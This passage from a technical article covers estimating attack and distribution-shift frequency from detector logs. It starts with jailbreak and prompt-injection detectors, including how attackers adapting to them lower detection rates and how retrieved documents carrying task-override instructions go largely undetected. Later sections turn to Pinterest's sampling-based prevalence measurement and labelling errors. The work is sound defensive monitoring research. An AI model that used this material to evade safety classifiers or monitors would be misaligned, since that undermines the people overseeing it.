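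| As many attacks, harder to detect | 1% | 0.45 | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| Twice as many, harder still to detect | 2% | 0.26 | 7.1% | 0.5% |

The last three situations look identical in the log, so an operator who reports that attacks have halved is right in one and badly wrong in the other two.

TPR varies widely even among attacks that nobody has adapted to the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues tested twelve families of published jailbreaks. With thresholds set on real requests, MTK's TPR ranged from 0.002 to 1.000 across families and language models. On Llama-3, the average TPR was 0.742 and the FPR was 0.032. If that model's attackers switched from an even mix of families to the least detectable one, the estimated frequency would be just below zero when the true frequency was 1%.

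The detector from *CTO* also did much worse on another kind of attack. Mayoral-Vilches tested whether it could detect retrieved documents containing instructions meant to override the user's task. At the threshold of 0.3 it detected 46 of 165 such documents, a TPR of 0.28, compared with 0.889 for jailbreak requests. At 0.2 it detected 88. It raised no false alarms on 70 harmless documents, but this result is compatible with an FPR as high as 4.2%.

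Defenders adapt too, which changes the error rates again. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of the model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The alarm rate could rise after such an update even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

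Updating a detector to catch one kind of attack can also affect its detection of others. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's reference prompts with examples of a poorly detected attack family, detection of that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.002 to 1.000, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 0.785 to 0.727. Anyone who updates the detector therefore has to remeasure its detection rates on attacks the update did not target as well.

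Blocking requests can change the frequency being estimated. Suppose 100 people each send one attack, the detector blocks 89, and each blocked sender makes two more attempts. The log contains 278 attacks instead of 100, although the number of attackers has not changed. If the detector had only recorded its verdicts, the extra attempts might never have occurred.

### Requests and senders

The share of requests that are attacks can differ greatly from the share of users who send attacks. Suppose 10,000 users send ten requests each, and 100 of the 100,000 requests are attacks. If 100 users sent one attack each, 1% of users are attackers, but if ten users sent ten each, 0.1% are. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is 0.1% of requests in both cases.

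Counting the users who raised an alarm would not give the share of attackers. With FPR = 0.067 and independent errors, half of harmless users would raise at least one alarm in ten requests. An operator could instead flag users who raise five or more alarms, which would happen to about 0.03% of harmless users. This rule is a new detector with its own TPR and FPR, and it would miss almost anyone who sent one attack and nine ordinary requests.

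The 0.03% is also too optimistic, because false alarms cluster by sender. OpenAI's documentation page *Cybersecurity checks* says that the company's safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work. Someone who does such work all day may raise an alarm with most requests. The sender-level error rates therefore have to come from whole histories of real users.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for both users and messages, though for signs of distress rather than attacks. It estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Counting users instead of messages therefore makes the first problem look seven times as common and the second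 five times as common.

Attacks could show the opposite pattern if a few senders automate them. Their frequency would then be hard to forecast, as with shifts that arrive in blocks.

### Two thresholds on the same log

A log that keeps the detector's scores gives an alarm rate at any threshold, so an operator can estimate the same frequency twice. With the WildJailbreak error rates, the estimates are

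(t₁ − 0.067) / 0.822 and (t₂ − 0.162) / 0.793

where t₁ is the alarm rate at the threshold of 0.3 and t₂ the alarm rate at 0.2. If 0.1% of requests are attacks and all four error rates hold, the alarm rates are 6.8% and 16.3%, and both estimates are 0.1%.

Now suppose that harmless requests in this deployment raise alarms more often than the test prompts did, 9% of the time at the higher threshold and 25% at the lower one. The estimated attack frequencies become 2.9% and 11.2%. Each is plausible by itself, but both are estimates for the same requests, so if they differ by more than sampling error allows, at least one assumed rate is wrong.

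How much sampling error allows depends mainly on the harmless calibration set. Both FPRs come from the same m0 prompts, and every alarm at the higher threshold is also an alarm at the lower one, so their errors partly cancel. When attacks are rare and the trace is long, the variance of the difference between the estimates is about

[FPR₁(1 − FPR₁)/J₁² + FPR₂(1 − FPR₂)/J₂² − 2 · FPR₁(1 − FPR₂)/(J₁J₂)] / m0

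With 210 prompts, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the estimates must differ by about 5 points for the difference to be significant. The 8.3-point difference above is significant. If the error rates were known exactly, 100,000 requests would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 points.

The check is much worse at detecting that attackers have adapted. If they have reduced TPR to 0.30 at the higher threshold and 0.70 at the lower one, while 0.1% of requests are still attacks, the estimates are 0.03% and 0.07%. Even with both FPRs known exactly, this gap would take more than three million requests to become statistically significant. When attacks are rare, a clear disagreement between the estimates usually means that an FPR is wrong.

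The two estimates can agree and still be wrong. Suppose 1% of requests are attacks, and half of these attacks have the same score distribution as harmless requests. That half triggers alarms at the same rate as harmless requests at every threshold, so both estimates are 0.5%, half the true rate.

### Published rates of flagged traffic

Developers have published several figures on flagged traffic, but these measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's newer classifiers on live Claude traffic for a month from December 2025, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The first of its two stages sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second for closer examination. Counting those referrals as alarms would give a rate about 110 times as high.

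The 0.05% is an alarm rate because it covers all queries, harmless or not. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a wider audience, calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it an FPR. The two rates are close when attacks are rare, but the estimator depends on their difference, so using 0.05% for both would give an attack frequency of zero.

The 0.05% figure means that the classifiers caught attacks in at most one query in 2,000. If they catch 90% of attacks, no more than 0.056% of queries were attacks, but if they catch only 10%, up to 0.5% could have been.

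Published measures of robustness do not supply the missing TPR. People recruited by Anthropic to attack the newer system found 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries, but that figure counts successful strategies, whereas TPR is the share of attack requests that raise an alarm. Anthropic also reports that the first generation of classifiers blocked 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have got past the model's own safety training. Attacks that the model would have refused anyway may raise alarms at a different rate.

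Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one, so a high alarm rate is partly a design choice. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* gives the share of affected sessions, while Anthropic says the checks run on every request. If each session contained 20 requests, blocks in 5% of sessions could mean that the classifiers flagged anywhere from 0.25% to 5% of requests.

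Another Fable 5 safeguard limits the model's help with developing competing language models, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by Willison (2026). The Executive Brief quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic and all the affected requests came from this group, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of the group's requests. The estimate counts all requests the safeguard would affect, some of which may not be attempts to build a competing model.

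When a detector has more than two outcomes, its error rates also depend on which outcomes count as alarms. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a defence that can allow a request, deny it or refer it to a human reviewer. Depending on how those outcomes are counted, the paper reports either an FPR of 11.70% and a TPR of 94.77% or an FPR of 1.51% and a TPR of 0.80% for the same run. The first pair gives a J of 0.83 and the second gives −0.007, so an alarm rate counted the second way provides almost no information about how often attacks occur.

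### Attacks of the kinds tested

An operator can still estimate the frequency of attacks of the kinds tested. With the detector in *CTO*, the operator could claim that requests like WildJailbreak's harmful prompts made up between 0% and 3.6% of traffic. This claim assumes that the harmless prompts resemble those in the deployment, and that different kinds of attack occur in the same proportions as in the test set. A useful report would also name the threshold, the version of the detector, and the unit counted.

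Running the same attack prompts through the detector after each update shows whether its TPR on those kinds of attack has changed, but not what current attackers are sending.

The minimum frequency calculated from FPR alone still holds when attackers adapt. In the worked example, though, the FPR might be as high as 0.11, which makes that minimum zero.

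## Pinterest's daily prevalence measurement: labelling a sample of the deployment

A log of verdicts can't show whether a detector has begun to miss attacks or other shifted inputs. That requires examining inputs from the deployment, including some that raised no alarm. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, does this daily to measure how much of what its users see breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Pinterest has classifiers that score content for risk, but the scores only influence which items receive a label, and the estimate comes from the labels. Pinterest could instead have corrected the classifiers' alarm rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula.

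### How the system samples and labels

Pinterest defines prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. A violating post with a thousand views therefore counts a thousand times as much as one with a single view. Each draw selects an item with a probability proportional to its weight:

weight = views^ν · (score^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and the risk score affect selection. If γ = 0, the score has no effect. The small constant ε gives items with scores near zero some chance of selection. Items without a score get the day's median score, so new content can also enter the sample.

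The paper's three example policy areas use between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day. A language model that can read images receives each sampled item with a description of the policy, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement, never to remove content.

Before the model can label a policy area, it has to reach a minimum quality on a gold set, a set of examples that Pinterest's policy specialists have labelled. After that, people check a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest retests the model on refreshed gold sets. In two policy areas, a majority vote of three model calls had an F1 score (a combined measure of false and missed positives) 1.8 and 0.6 points below that of a single trained reviewer. A majority vote of three human reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points above the single reviewer. The model's labels are thus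 nearly as good as a single reviewer's and cost about 5% as much.

Each daily estimate has a 95% interval of ±1.96 standard errors, calculated from how much the weighted results vary between draws. By comparing seven-day averages, Pinterest can typically detect a relative change of 5.0% to 6.5%, such as a rise from 1% to 1.065%. More labels would not always make smaller changes detectable, because in many policy areas Dobi and colleagues attribute day-to-day variation more to ambiguous cases and changes in what people post than to sampling.

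Over a year of daily runs, the share of violating items in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high in three policy areas when sampling used the risk scores as when it used views alone. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential, and the paper's only trend chart is illustrative. Outsiders can reproduce the published simulations, but they cannot check whether labelling errors are small relative to the prevalence being measured.

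### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

The same method can estimate how often shift occurs. Suppose a trace has N inputs. Let yᵢ be 1 if input i is shifted and 0 if it is not, and let πᵢ be the probability that the operator selects it for labelling. The inverse-probability-weighted estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum covers only the labelled inputs. An input with a 10% chance of selection counts as ten inputs when it is selected. On average it contributes 0.10 × 10 · yᵢ, which is yᵢ, so the expected total is the true number of shifted inputs. This holds however bad the detector is, provided the operator knows every πᵢ and none of them is zero. Pinterest's version allows for repeated draws and divides by an estimate of total views from the same sample.

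In the first worked example, 10,000 inputs produced 670 alarms, 180 of them correct, and 20 shifted inputs raised no alarm. Suppose a reviewer labels every alarm and gives each of the other 9,330 inputs a 10% chance of being labelled, for about 1,603 labels in total. The next table compares this stream with one that has the same number of alarms but a TPR of 0.30.

| | TPR = 0.90 | TPR = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
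| Shifted inputs | 200 | 680 |
| Alarms | 670 | 670 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 204 |
| Shifted inputs expected among the 933 unflagged labels | 2 | 48 |
| Estimate from alarms alone | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Weighted estimate, on average | 2.0% | 6.8% |

A reviewer who examined only alarms would see almost no difference between the two streams, although the second has more than three times as much shift. Such a review sets πᵢ to zero for every unflagged input, so no weighting can account for those inputs. The confirmed alarms still give a lower bound of 1.8% on the shift in the first stream, without any assumption about FPR.

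The labels on unflagged inputs also let an operator estimate the detector's TPR. In the second stream, the weighted counts are 204 correct alarms and about 476 misses, so the estimated TPR is 0.30. An operator who had assumed 0.90 would learn that this was too high.

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses this design to keep a detector's miss rate below 5%. The paper calls the miss rate the FPR because it treats familiar inputs as the positive class. In the experiments, an expert labels every input until the system has enough evidence to set a safe threshold. After that, the expert labels every alarm and a random 20% of the remaining inputs, and each miss found in that 20% counts five times. With simulated scores, this first stage took about 14,200 inputs when 2.5% were shifted and 1,800 when 20% were. The expert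 saw roughly 354 shifted inputs in both cases, so the method is slower when shift is rare mainly because shifted inputs take longer to arrive. *ASAT* (2025) uses similar feedback to update the detector's scores as well as its threshold. To estimate frequency, a system with a moving threshold has to record each input's chance of selection at the time, because it cannot work out that chance from the final threshold.

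### What a poor score does to the interval

If the operator selects inputs independently, the variance of the weighted estimate for the trace is

Var(p̂) = (1/N²) Σ yᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ

with the sum over all N inputs. Only shifted inputs contribute, and those with a small chance of selection contribute most. In the first stream, the variance comes entirely from the 20 misses, and the standard error is 0.13 percentage points. Random sampling with the same 1,603 labels would give 0.32 points, and it would need about 5,300 labels to match the weighted design. In the second stream, 476 shifted inputs have only a 10% chance of selection, and the standard error is 0.65 points. Random sampling would give 0.60. A bad detector can therefore make guided sampling less precise than no guidance at all, but the estimate remains right on average.

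Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They created 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, and drew 10,000 labels at a time. Using the risk score with γ = 1 made intervals about 46% narrower than sampling by views alone, which would need roughly 3.4 times as many labels to match that width. They then made the score progressively worse at separating violating items from the rest. The intervals widened by 27% and then 63%, but the bias never exceeded 0.3% of the true prevalence.

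Relying too heavily on the score also makes the estimate less precise. With γ = 4, about 20% of the sampled items were violating, compared with 1.9% at γ = 1, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide. Violating items with low scores were rarely selected, but when one was, its large weight dominated the estimate. The six- to elevenfold increases in Pinterest's production samples therefore don't by themselves show how precise its estimates are. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that gives enough positive examples.

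Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, found similar limits when estimating the error rates of deployed classifiers. On breast cancer data with 50 labels, sampling guided by the classifier's scores was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling, where efficiency is the inverse of the mean squared error. Dividing the data into groups and using the scores only within each group raised this to 1.65. On handwritten digits with 100 labels, the combined method was almost nine times as efficient as random sampling, but on another set of digits the scores worked better without the groups.

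Small counts remain a problem whatever score is used. In the first stream, there is a 12% chance that the sample includes none of the 20 misses. The estimate is then 1.8%, and a standard error calculated from the labelled inputs would be zero, because every shifted input found was certain to be labelled. But such a sample is compatible with as many as 28 misses. An operator who finds no shift among the unflagged inputs should report the upper limit on the number of misses instead of zero.

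Pinterest also doesn't need new error rates when it replaces the classifier that supplies risk scores. It draws samples with both the old and the new scores and confirms that the two estimates agree within sampling error.

### Prediction-powered inference

Weighted sampling uses the detector to choose what to label. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, instead starts from the predictions for every input and corrects their average with a random labelled sample. For a detector, the steps are:

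1. Calculate the alarm rate t over the whole trace.
2. Label a random sample of inputs from the same deployment.
3. In that sample, subtract the share of inputs that are shifted from the share that raised alarms.
4. Subtract this difference from t.

In the first worked example, 1,000 random inputs would produce about 49 false alarms and 2 misses, so the difference in step 3 is 4.7 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 6.7% alarm rate gives a shift rate of 2.0%, and the operator doesn't have to estimate TPR or FPR.

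Angelopoulos and colleagues give the standard error as √(σ²₁/m + σ²₂/N), where m is the number of labelled inputs, σ²₁ is the variance of verdict minus label, and σ²₂ is the variance of the verdicts. The method needs fewer labels when predictions are usually right. For example, showing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labels with the method and 449 without it.

Prediction-powered inference works badly for this detector when shift is rare. If 2% of inputs are shifted, its standard error with 1,000 labels is 0.74 points, compared with 0.44 for the labels alone. The detector disagrees with the reviewer on 5.1% of inputs, so the correction for its errors is noisier than an estimate from the labels alone. If 20% of inputs were shifted, prediction-powered inference would do better, with a standard error of 0.88 points instead of 1.26.

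A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the detector's contribution by a factor chosen to reduce the variance. In the 2% example, the best factor is about 0.24, which lowers the standard error to 0.39 points, slightly better than labels alone. Weighted sampling would lower it further, to 0.23 points by its variance formula, with labels for all 670 alarms and 330 unflagged inputs. However, about half of such samples would contain no shifted inputs that the detector missed, and so would understate the uncertainty.

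### Which changes each method tolerates

The difference in step 3 equals (1 − p) · FPR − p · (1 − TPR), so it depends on the shift frequency as well as the error rates. An operator who reuses an old difference after the frequency has changed will get a biased estimate. The Rogan–Gladen estimator avoids this bias because it uses only TPR and FPR. The table shows expected estimates for a detector whose labels date from a period with p = 2%, TPR = 0.90 and FPR = 0.05.

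| Change since then | True frequency | Rogan–Gladen, old error rates | Prediction-powered, old labels | Prediction-powered, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| More shift | 10% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| FPR rises to 0.07 | 2% | 4.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| TPR falls to 0.50 | 2% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |

Lee and colleagues showed the effect of a changed frequency by simulating language-model judges. They held the true accuracy of the test answers at 50% and varied the accuracy of the calibration answers from 25% to 75%, without changing the judge's error rates. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was unbiased in every case, while the prediction-powered estimate was biased whenever the two accuracies differed. Fiedler similarly concludes that PPI++ needs labels from each model under evaluation, whereas the error rates used in Rogan–Gladen can be reused across several models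 if they are stable.

Angelopoulos and colleagues themselves switch methods when class frequencies change. They counted plankton in 329,832 underwater images from 2014 with the help of labels from 2013. Plankton made up a different share of the images in 2013, so they used the confusion-matrix form of the Rogan–Gladen correction. Their interval contained the true count, unlike an interval from the raw predictions. *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024) applies the same correction but warns that a classifier's known performance could stop being accurate when the data change in other ways.

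Rogan–Gladen is therefore the better choice when the detector can't be checked regularly, provided its error rates are stable. If a reviewer can label a fresh random sample in each period, the operator can use prediction-powered inference or weighted sampling, which don't assume stable error rates. The operator can also use the new labels to check whether the old TPR and FPR still hold and, if they do, return to Rogan–Gladen between reviews.

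### What a reviewer can label

All of these estimates assume that someone can decide whether an input is shifted. Pinterest's reviewers apply a written policy. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), a related paper on measuring prevalence in Pinterest's experiments, describes its estimates as unbiased for prevalence "as defined by the labeling rubric". An estimate of how often shift occurs would also depend on the instructions given to the reviewers.

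New classes are usually the easiest to label. Vishwakarma and colleagues define an out-of-distribution input as one that belongs to no training class. Their example is a model trained to distinguish normal brain scans from those of people with Alzheimer's disease, where an expert can recognise a scan that shows some other disease. A new camera or hospital can be even easier to label, because the file may record where the image came from. If every file did, the operator could count the shifted inputs directly instead of using a detector to estimate their frequency.

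Gradual changes in appearance are harder. A reviewer looking at a slightly hazy street scene has to decide how much haze the training data contained and how much more counts as shift. Two careful reviewers may draw the line in different places. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, measure this kind of disagreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

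Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Pinterest treats a low κ as a sign that the policy is ambiguous or that training has failed.

Suppose two reviewers each mark 50 of 1,000 street scenes as shifted, but only 20 scenes are on both lists. They agree on 94% of the scenes, mostly ones that neither marked, but chance would give 90.5%, so κ is only 0.37. The estimated frequency of shift is 2% if both reviewers must mark a scene and 8% if one is enough. Labelling more scenes would make both estimates more precise but would not show which is correct. The operator has to improve the definition of shift first, for example by giving reviewers reference photographs of the mildest haze that counts as shift.

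Under some shifts, single inputs have no correct label. If a hospital starts to see more elderly patients, each scan may resemble scans in the training data even though the mix has changed. The shifts that Jaziri and colleagues constructed are also of this kind. A test that compares whole windows of data suits these cases better.

An operator who mainly wants to know the risk can ask reviewers whether the model's output was wrong, as Marsigli and Lopez de Haro do. Weighted sampling then estimates the error rate directly, without a definition of shift. But this question can take more time and expertise to answer. A reviewer may need only seconds to recognise that a colonoscopy image came from different equipment, but checking the outline of a polyp requires a clinician.

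### When the labeller is wrong

Reviewers and language models also make labelling errors, which affect the estimate in the same way as a detector's errors. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of shifted inputs and wrongly marks 1% of familiar ones as shifted. If 2% of inputs are actually shifted, the expected estimate from weighted labels is 2.8%. This is much closer to the true frequency than the detector's alarm rate of 6.7%, but still 40% too high.

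Most of the excess comes from unflagged inputs. With the first stream's design, the reviewer would wrongly mark about nine of the 933 unflagged inputs as shifted, and each mistake would count ten times. The reviewer would mark only about 11 unflagged inputs as shifted in total, so a specialist could easily recheck them all. At Pinterest, specialists similarly review heavily viewed items that the model labels as violating on several consecutive days, and decide whether each one is a labelling mistake, an ambiguity in the policy or a new kind of violation.

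Dobi and colleagues calculate that if the true prevalence is 0.1%, a labeller that finds 90% of violations and wrongly marks 0.1% of other content will report almost twice the true figure. They give the Rogan–Gladen formula as an optional correction for these errors. In production, they prefer to leave the estimate uncorrected and monitor the labeller's error rates, because the correction adds uncertainty, as it did in the antibody survey.

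Those error rates must be measured on content like that in the daily sample. Tian and colleagues explain that a gold set deliberately contains many rare and borderline cases, so it is good for finding weaknesses but does not represent ordinary content. In one policy area, the vote of three model calls had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than the single reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate on that gold set was at least 2.7%. If the reviewer had a 2.7% false-positive rate on ordinary content, a true prevalence of 0.1% would be measured as about 2.8%. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the labeller's errors on items drawn and weighted in the same way as the daily sample, and using most of the checks on items that do not violate the policy.
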